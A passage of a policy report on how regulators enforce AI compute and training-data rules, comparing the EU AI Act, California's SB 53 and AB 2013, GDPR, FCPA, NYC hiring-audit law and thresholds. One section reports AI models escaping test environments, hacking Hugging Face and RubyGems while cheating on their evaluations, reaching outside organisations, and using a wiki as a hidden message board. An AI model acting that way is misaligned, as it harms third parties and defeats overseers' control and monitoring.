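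The Commission's guidelines could start the two-week notification period earlier, because under them a provider may have to notify once it can "reasonably foresee" that crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations is "reasonably likely". Suppose a company plans a model with 150 to 250 billion parameters and 8 to 12 trillion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take between 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Most of that range is above the threshold, so the Commission could argue that crossing it was already reasonably likely. More than two months later, the company settles on 180 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, or 1.08 × 10^25 operations, and can hardly deny that it knows it will cross the threshold. The deadline could therefore differ by more than two months, depending on whether the period starts when the company could foresee crossing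 the threshold or when it knew.

Continuous training makes these points harder to identify, because the provider may never commit to one large run. Suppose a model has used 8 × 10^24 operations and uses another 2 × 10^23 each week. It will reach the threshold in ten weeks. If managers approve a year of training at once, the company knows on the first day that the model will cross the threshold. If they approve four weeks at a time, the company can say that it knew only at the third approval, two weeks before the crossing. The training is the same in both cases, but approving it in shorter blocks gives the company a later deadline.

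Erben and colleagues suggest that in such cases the duty should begin when a provider commits to a training regime that it projects will cross the threshold within a set period. A company that approves training in short blocks could still deny making that commitment, unless the regulator also looked at its budgets and chip contracts.

Large-scale later training also shortens the timeline. The developer reuses an existing architecture and may need fewer experiments, so it can skip the second point and much of the third. When one company continues training another's model, Erben and colleagues would require notification once it is reasonably certain that the combined total will cross the threshold.

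### Estimates and accepted gaps

The Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates depends on the provider's "best judgement". A provider whose estimate turns out to be 40% too low may still have followed the guidelines if it honestly expected to be within the margin and documented its assumptions and uncertainties.

This protection is limited because the Act itself contains no 30% margin and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

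The Commission is more lenient about models already on the market before 2 August 2025. If information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, providers do not have to retrain these models or make them "unlearn" material, but they must disclose and justify the gap in both their copyright policy and their public summary. Providers of newer models cannot rely on this allowance.

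The fallback limit for downstream modifiers takes another approach, because it replaces the missing figure instead of excusing the gap.

### Demands for information

The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, as well as "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That wording probably allows it to ask for a new estimate when records are missing, as well as for existing files. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply, the deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong answer. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

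A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading, even if the lawyers relied on an incomplete inventory.

Article 101 allows the same maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for a wrong answer as for breaking the main rules. As with other breaches, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that has no compute total and receives a request has roughly three options:

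- It can admit that it has no figure. The answer is true, but it may prove that the provider broke its duty to document its compute.
- It can make a new estimate and explain the method. This does not undo the earlier breach, but it gives the Commission something to check.
- It can invent a figure, which adds a false answer to the missing documentation.

An open-source provider that is exempt from the documentation duty could admit to having no figure without confessing to a breach.

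The rules for high-risk systems punish false answers less severely than most other breaches. Under the European Union's *Article 99* (2024), a company that gives national authorities wrong information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for breaching most duties on high-risk systems. A company that has committed a serious breach might therefore decide that a false answer is worth the risk.

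A company can also face consequences years after giving a false answer. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for fines, the Commission can reopen a case it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if the conduct was continuing. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a failure to notify counts as continuing, a company that crosses the threshold in 2027 and notices in 2030 could face a fine until at least 2035, so it has reason to keep its training logs until then.

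### Honest mistakes under SB 53

California's SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making certain false statements, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

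The exception applies only if the statement was both sincere and reasonable. Suppose two developers each say that their model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and both turn out to be wrong. One ran extensive tests that missed the problem, so its statement was probably reasonable. The other ran no tests, so it had little basis for its statement, even if it sincerely believed it.

The California State Assembly lists this exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated whether punishing false statements would discourage developers from discussing risk at all. One thought the penalty did more good than harm as long as the law also forced developers to discuss risk in some detail.

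The ban has less effect when a developer does not know how much compute it uses. A developer that wrongly believes it is below the threshold may publish nothing, which the ban does not cover.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These recommendations do not change the law by themselves, but few other AI rules require an official to consider whether companies can know that they are covered.

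### The GDPR's accountability principle

The GDPR requires a company to show that it complies. Article 5 lists the main principles for handling personal data, such as having a lawful basis for using the data and collecting it for specific purposes. Article 5(2), known as the accountability principle, makes the company responsible for following these principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate" that it does.

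Under the GDPR, a company that relies on consent to use personal data must be able to show that people gave it. The regulator does not have to prove that they never consented. If a regulator asks why a company trained a model on customers' messages, and the company replies that it no longer knows what the customers agreed to, the missing record therefore hurts the company. Facebook's privacy engineers worried about this kind of question in 2021.

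The maximum fine for breaching the GDPR's principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is half that for failing to keep the processing records that Article 30 requires. In the *Deutsche Wohnen* case in 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that authorities can impose fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. But it held that a company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised it was breaking the law.

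In another 2023 judgment, the Court held that a company's failure to keep an Article 30 record does not in itself make the processing unlawful, so the failure does not automatically give people a right to have their data erased.

The AI Act has no equally general principle for general-purpose models, though parts of the Commission's guidelines come close. A provider that disputes its model's classification as posing systemic risk has to supply the evidence. Providers that have not signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice should explain how they comply by other means and may receive more requests for information. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the guidelines give no legal basis for expecting this information without a request from the Commission.

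### Punishing poor records

The United States has punished companies for poor financial records since 1977, when Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Investigations after Watergate had led more than 400 companies to admit making questionable or illegal payments, many of which they had disguised in their accounts. A bribe was hard to prove when a company had recorded it as a consulting fee. Congress therefore banned bribery of foreign officials and separately required companies with securities registered in the US to keep accurate books.

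These accounting provisions require records that "in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly reflect" a company's transactions and use of its assets. They also require internal controls, such as rules on who can approve a payment. Reasonable detail means the level that would satisfy prudent officials in managing their own affairs. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, can bring a civil case over inaccurate books without proving that anyone paid a bribe or intended to mislead. Criminal charges require that someone knowingly falsified records, evaded controls or failed to set them up.

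The provisions also cover records that another firm holds. If a company owns no more than half of the voting power in another business, it only has to try in good faith to use its influence to get that business to keep proper controls. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to ask its cloud supplier or data vendor for records, without punishing the developer if they refused.

The AI Act's documentation duty works similarly. A provider that has no record or estimate of its compute breaches that duty, even if its model is harmless and was trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission can establish this breach without calculating the true total.

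Financial records are easier to judge than records of computation. By 1977 accountants had long-established standards, and listed companies already had outside auditors. AI companies still disagree about which computation to count toward a model, so two careful developers could keep very different records. The American law requires a listed company to account for the money it spends on chips, but not for the number of operations that went into each model.

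### Deleting models: the Everalbum order

An authority also depends on records when it orders a company to undo a breach. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over its use of customers' photos for face recognition. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), this was apparently the first settlement in which the FTC made a company delete both improperly obtained data and the technology developed from it.

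Everalbum launched its Ever app in 2015 and in February 2017 added "Friends", a feature that used face recognition to organise photos. The FTC alleged that the company switched face recognition on automatically and that only users in three US states and the EU could turn it off. It also alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely.

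According to the FTC's complaint, between September 2017 and August 2019 the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets to make four new datasets, which it used to develop its technology. Sorenson, writing for Harvard's law and technology journal, notes that the company marketed face recognition to business customers, including law enforcement and military clients.

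The FTC's final order required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. The company had to confirm the deletions in sworn statements. It also had to submit a compliance report after a year, which the FTC said it would publish, according to MediaPost. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind the remedy, which is that companies already have to give up money they made by breaking the law, so they should also give up algorithms built from unlawfully obtained data.

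The words "in part" meant that a model trained on users' photos had to be deleted even if its training set also included public photos. To comply, Everalbum had to know which datasets contained its users' faces, which models it had trained on each one, and whether engineers had built later models from those models. Everalbum had four datasets, so a few employees could probably have worked this out from memory, but a company with thousands of datasets and no data lineage records could not.

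The order's definition covers models developed with the photos, but it does not specify how to treat models whose training data is unknown. If a company cannot tell whether a valuable model used the photos, the company has an incentive to assume the model did not. The FTC would struggle to disprove that, because statistical tests for training data are weak. Deleting every doubtful model would be safer for users, but it could destroy many that never used their photos.

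### The incentive not to measure

If ignorance were a full excuse, a company near a compute threshold would be better off not measuring its compute. Suppose the extra duties for a model with systemic risk cost €5 million a year and keeping a compute log costs €100,000. A company that keeps no log saves both amounts if the law accepts its ignorance. Even a fine of €15 million would not deter it if the chance of being caught were only one in five, because the expected fine would be €3 million, less than the company saves.

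US law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the bribery ban in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, people are treated as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe otherwise. US export rules use a similar definition and allow officials to infer knowledge from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". Whether the new chip rule requires a licence depends on what the exporter knows, so a supplier could not protect itself by refusing to ask who a data centre's customers are. Officials would still need evidence of avoidance, such as an email telling staff not to add up the total.

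Punishing every missing record would remove the need for such evidence, but it would burden small companies more than large ones. A specialist who costs €100,000 a year would take up 0.001% of revenue at a company that earns €10 billion, and 5% at one that earns €2 million. The AI Act's fines can add to the imbalance. For high-risk systems, Article 99 limits a small firm's fine to the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, has no such limit for small firms. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore face a maximum fine of €300,000 for breaching a duty on high-risk systems, but €15 million for breaching one on general-purpose models. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on such a firm.

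Strict rules on compute records are easier to justify than strict rules on data records. A developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run has little excuse for not keeping a log of it. Few small firms can afford a training run close to 10^25 operations, and firms far below that level can show it with their chip bills. Casper and colleagues also support accepting reasonable estimates, which reduces the burden further.

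Duties concerning data, by contrast, apply to small developers, and tracing undocumented data can cost more than training a small model. A negligence standard can allow for this if authorities ask what a careful company of that size would have recorded at the time. A small firm that saved its licences and download dates would have a defence even if it could not identify every web page, while a large developer that chose not to label its sources would have none.

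## What has happened when authorities have tried to enforce such rules?

By early December 2026 the EU's AI Office had demanded information from more than 30 companies, but the European Commission had announced no fine under the rules for general-purpose models. In response to California's law on training data, some companies have published general statements, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued the state. Two older rules, on hiring software in New York City and on energy use in European data centres, have been in force long enough for outsiders to count how many companies report. In both cases most did not, and the counts alone do not show why.

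### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission sent its first requests on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Other accounts give later dates, mainly because the Commission announced the requests several times. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published that Wednesday, that the Commission had first used its powers that week. She posted about the requests on LinkedIn at the weekend, and the Commission spoke about them again on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

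The Commission itself says "more than 30" companies received questions. A spokesman said they were in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv applies the figure only to questions about copyright, and says some developers of the most advanced models received separate questions on security. The total could be slightly higher if some companies received only the security questions.

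Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left some providers off the list of recipients because it had been in close contact with them for months. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered earlier, informal questions. Their replies may show why these companies did not publish or respond, but not how good the industry's records are in general.

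On security, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. He infers from the letters that the AI Office expects every provider to have already checked whether its models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. None of these accounts mentions a question about how much compute a company had used, so the requests do not yet show whether companies can produce that figure.

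The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer risks a fine only after the Commission has sent a second request. A false or misleading answer can bring a fine from the first letter. A company with no records therefore has some reason not to answer at first, and the Commission would lose weeks before learning whether there was anything to find.

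### The missing training summaries

Providers' duty to publish a training summary began in August 2025, a year before enforcement. Well into that year, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Some companies had put a paragraph or two about their data in other documents.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026 AIAL had found 39 and believed another 20 were missing. If so, about two-thirds of the expected summaries existed. The 20 exclude older models whose deadline has not yet passed. This count is AIAL's preliminary judgement, because outsiders have to work out which models are on the EU market and when each one arrived.

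Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, written before enforcement began, suggests that the large providers were delaying, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. It adds that they may not have wanted to admit that they all rely on much the same public data. The rush of summaries around the deadline fits this explanation, because a company that had lost track of its sources would have struggled to complete the form even once fines became possible.

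Some companies may also have spent the year reconstructing their records, or completed the form with poor ones, since parts of it accept broad answers. The largest developers have the staff to complete a form, so withholding seems the more likely explanation for them. Across all 20 missing summaries, the evidence does not show which companies had no records, which kept them private, and which thought the rule did not cover them.

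### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has gone furthest in two cases about safety incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both cases show how the Commission gets facts that only the developer holds, although neither concerns training compute or data.

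The European Commission first relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was in close contact with both companies, but the Commission had not said whether either had received a formal request, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October Virkkunen confirmed that both had received one, as had several Chinese companies, in an interview reported in *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026). The AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

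According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission then asked for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A company may not know how many incidents there have been, because it can count only those that somebody noticed. On 11 September, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a site that distributes software to programmers. It is unclear from Cornelißen's account whether OpenAI already knew about the attack.

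In another incident, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the public confirmation. Regnier would not say when the incident report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI delayed it. If it came only in September, and the leaders had known since August, OpenAI had the information and was slow to pass it on.

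Even a full set of facts might not settle these cases, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and both hacks happened during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted unnamed people who said the Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly.

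Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

### The AI Office's staff

*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, cites a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen saying that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, which is the most useful figure for enforcement. The Commission expected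 to add about 40 posts in 2027.

That would bring the two units to about 111 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that they needed at least 200. It also puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million the UK used to start its AI safety institute.

The Office can draw on outside help. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and three new reporting channels, one each for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build on other firms' models. The last could help a company that cannot get documentation from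 the original developer.

None of this gives the Office an independent way to measure compute. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, calls for the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. The small staff may be slowing the Office, but four months is a short time for a new regulator, and no case has yet failed for lack of staff.

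### California's AB 2013

OpenAI and Anthropic posted training data statements under AB 2013 around the time it took effect in January 2026, and Google has published one too. The statements mostly describe broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic data, so readers cannot tell from them whether a company knows every source it used or has only a rough idea. The law asks for a "high-level summary", so vague wording is not necessarily a breach.

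AB 2013 does not name an enforcing agency or set a penalty. Lawyers expect California's Attorney General to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each undocumented system, a company with ten such systems would pay at most $25,000, a trivial sum for a large developer. A court could also count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and a novelist would struggle to show that a vague summary caused such a loss.

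In the best-known court case under AB 2013, the developer xAI sued California's Attorney General at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. xAI argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, force it to speak against its will, and leave it guessing how much detail to give. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but did not finally decide whether it is constitutional. xAI's argument was weak partly because it described its secrets only in general terms and did not identify datasets or methods that set it apart from competitors.

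xAI's trade secret argument makes sense only if the company knows a good deal about its data. Its objection is to telling, and it has made that objection openly in court. Its complaint about vagueness concerns a different obstacle, unclear scope, and other developers could raise it sincerely, since the law does not say what counts as one data point. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 18 transparency policies by Fung and colleagues, which found that public disclosures often fail because the information is poor or because companies find loopholes. Both problems are possible under AB 2013, and without an authority that asks to see the records behind a statement, nobody can tell which one explains a vague answer.

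### New York City's rule on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to score, classify or recommend job applicants. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias by race and sex every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

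Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters weigh a score equally with an interview has no duty to publish anything. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its tool, and does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

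The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody outside the companies knows. If 5% did, about 20 had to publish an audit, and the 18 that published make the rate about 90%. If 60% did, about 235 had to publish, and the rate was only 8%. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing notice could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law did not apply.

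An employer may not know whether it is exempt. It may have bought recruitment software without learning how the software ranks people, and may have no record of how much weight its recruiters give the ranking. Other employers may have found a convenient reason to decide that they were exempt. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for fair selection. The ratio compares the rate at which a tool selects one group with the rate for the group it selects most often. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

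The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 cases of possible non-compliance. The companies' records had not changed between the two reviews, so the difference came from how carefully each reviewer looked and what each counted as a likely breach.

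The department also relied on complaints, but it received only two in the law's first two years. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 information line, about three-quarters did not reach the right place. The audit is good evidence of a weak regulator, but it does not remove the uncertainty about scope, because the 17 cases were only possible violations and confirming one would require evidence of how the employer used its software.

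### Energy reporting by data centres

An EU rule adopted in 2024 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report information including their energy and water use. A 500-kilowatt data centre could run a few hundred H100 chips. The rule covers all computing, not just AI, and the first reports were due in September 2024.

Only about a third of the data centres that the Commission believed were covered had reported by its first technical assessment, in 2025. This share is uncertain because the Commission had to estimate how many sites were above the limit. The data it received had gaps and implausible values.

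Simple arithmetic can expose some of these errors. Operators report both a site's total energy use and the part used by its computers, and the total cannot be smaller than the part. An operator that reports 8 gigawatt-hours in total and 10 for the computers has made a mistake. But if an operator enters both figures in the same wrong unit, their ratio still looks normal, and only a meter reading or an electricity bill would reveal the error.

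Some operators probably lacked part of the information. Many data centres rent space to customers who own the servers, so the operator has the electricity bill but may know little about the equipment. Such an operator could still have reported its total energy use, so missing information does not explain why it would report nothing. It may not have heard of the rule, may have wanted to keep its figures from competitors, or may have expected no penalty (EU law leaves penalties to each member state). The reporting rate does not show which of these reasons applied.

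The public can do little checking because the EU database publishes only totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. National authorities, however, can inspect a site's equipment to determine whether the site is covered, which is much easier than finding out how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

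## Would other rules, or better records, make enforcement easier?

Every proposed replacement for compute thresholds would still require company records, but some would use records that companies are more likely to have. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests comparing triggers for regulation by when a company can know the figure, how hard the figure is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. By these criteria, annual spending is the easiest trigger for a company to apply, and training data is the hardest for an outsider to check.

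| Trigger | What the company must know | When it can know | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used, under an agreed count | Estimate before training, total afterwards | Rough limits from chips, bills and electricity |
| Revenue or research spending | Group accounts, and which spending counts | Budget in advance, total at year end | Audited accounts, if they separate AI spending |
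| Cost of training | Chip-hours and prices for each model | Budget before training | Invoices, except for chips the developer owns |
| Capability | Test results | During or after training | The same tests, given access to the model |
| Number of users | Users of every service built on the model | After release | Hosting companies' records, but not private copies |
| Use | What customers do with the system | When someone puts it to use | The user's practices, by inspection |
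| Training data | Sources and contents | As it collects the data | Very little without access to the data |

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for keeping compute thresholds. It argues that compute is easy to calculate and that cloud companies can help verify it without learning a developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to select models for closer examination. Tests of each model would then determine which safety measures its developer needs.

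They would also count only pre-training, the run that a company is most likely to have logged. When they wrote, later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Leaving out later training has since become riskier, because it made up around 20% of the total training compute for DeepSeek's R1.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (October 2024) argues that the alternatives to compute thresholds would hurt start-ups. Without a threshold to filter models, regulators would have to demand expensive safety tests of every new one, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. It proposes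 that governments make access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in regulation. This would give a developer that had never added up its compute a strong reason to do so.

According to *Beyond Training*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that risk does not rise steadily with training compute, and that much of a model's ability depends on how people use it. Heim and Koessler accept that some small models are dangerous and some large ones harmless, but reply that she misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which are meant as a first filter. They say such a filter can miss some risky models and still be useful if other rules cover them.

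Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) that companies already want to use less compute because it is a cost. Banks want to grow, so rules based on their size at least work against that incentive, whereas a compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less. He also argued that any fixed threshold works less well over time. If lawmakers keep raising it, smaller firms will soon match the regulated models with less compute, and if they leave it alone, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

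Forecasts support his second point. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 operations in February 2025, and that Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The dispute continues in Congress. In October 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

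Lawmakers can update a threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and evidence that models are harmless are reasons to raise it. Lowering it would create a new record-keeping problem, because a company might need the exact amount of compute used to train an older model that was once well below the threshold.

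Rapid growth makes imprecise records less of a problem. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so the two usual estimates, which differ by roughly a factor of two, are about six months of growth apart. A developer that keeps scaling up will soon be clearly over the threshold by either estimate. But if a developer stays just below the threshold, or shifts its spending to other stages as OpenAI did with GPT-5, it could remain unclear for years whether it has crossed the threshold.

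### Compute used to answer questions

Current thresholds mostly ignore inference, which means running a trained model. The EU counts inference that produces a model's training data, but not the compute used to answer customers. This mattered less before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Such models do better on many tasks when they have more compute for each question. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training but might take only 10^24 if the model made repeated attempts or reasoned for longer. The model would then fall below every threshold now in force for general models with systemic or catastrophic risk.

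A model with 50 billion active parameters performs about 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes about 5 × 10^13 operations. If the same model instead makes 100 attempts of 20,000 tokens each and selects the best, the answer takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, or 4,000 times as many, although the training total is the same.

Inference is also harder to record than training. A developer carries out a few long training runs, but a popular service receives millions of short requests, many of them from other programs. A regulator would learn little about a model's ability from the total compute used, since 4,000 short answers take as much compute as one difficult one. The regulator would need to know how much compute went into individual answers, and logging that could expose what users asked. One company may train the model, another run it, and a third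 build software that calls it hundreds of times for one task. If the developer has published the parameters, people can run the model on their own machines and leave no record with anyone.

*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. The ratings assume that the company cooperates, and none of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The ratings are one author's judgement. A second person checked seven of them, agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two.

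The American chip rule partly avoids the problem by measuring the capacity a customer rents, whether for training or inference. That works for export controls but does not identify a capable model. Caputo (2025) makes the wider point that regulators could roughly predict a new model's abilities as long as progress came from larger pre-training runs, and that rules built on such predictions weaken as progress comes from other sources.

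### Company spending and training cost

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Under its sample wording, a rule would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company's finance department already tracks its annual spending, which changes more slowly than its technology. The rule also would not require deciding when an updated model becomes a new one, because a covered company could report on all its models at regular intervals.

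A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at this scale that any such attempt would be obvious. They do not fully answer the objection that the rule could miss dangerous models from smaller developers. For instance, a version that counted only spending on compute would miss the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai unless the limit were far lower.

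The accounting would also take some work, because a large technology company would have to decide how much of its engineers' time and shared chips counted as advanced AI research. But an error would rarely matter for the largest developers. In 2024, OpenAI's research compute alone cost about five times the proposed limit.

Revenue is an even simpler test because it requires no judgement about what counts as AI research. California and New York use it only with a compute threshold. A revenue test alone would cover retailers that only experiment with AI and miss a well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything.

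A threshold based on the cost of training, such as the $100 million threshold that New York dropped, is tied more closely to the model, and companies can use their invoices to check whether they have reached it. It also excludes more small developers as computing gets cheaper. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, and it would buy twice as many if the price halved.

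With that adjustment, two companies could do identical training and fall on different sides of the threshold if one got a discount. A developer that owns its chips pays no hourly price and would have to calculate one from the hardware's purchase price, electricity costs and expected life. It would still need records of which chip-hours were used for each model, as it would to estimate compute.

### What a model can do and how many people use it

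Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Companies with equally capable models would then have the same duties, however much compute they had used. Someone with access to a model could also test its capabilities even if the company had lost its old training logs.

Researchers disagree about how well outsiders could check a model's capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* predicts that outsiders could reproduce test results more easily than verify compute. Heim and Koessler think capabilities are much harder to verify than compute, because small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results and failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Both views are plausible, because repeating a published test is easy, but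 establishing that a model cannot help someone make a weapon takes expertise that few regulators have.

Timing is a more serious difficulty, since nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous result triggered new duties, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A company near a compute threshold has the same reason not to measure its total, but avoiding tests for danger would do more harm, because the public relies on developers to discover these dangers.

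A government can reduce that incentive by requiring the tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The regulator would still need a way to choose which models to evaluate.

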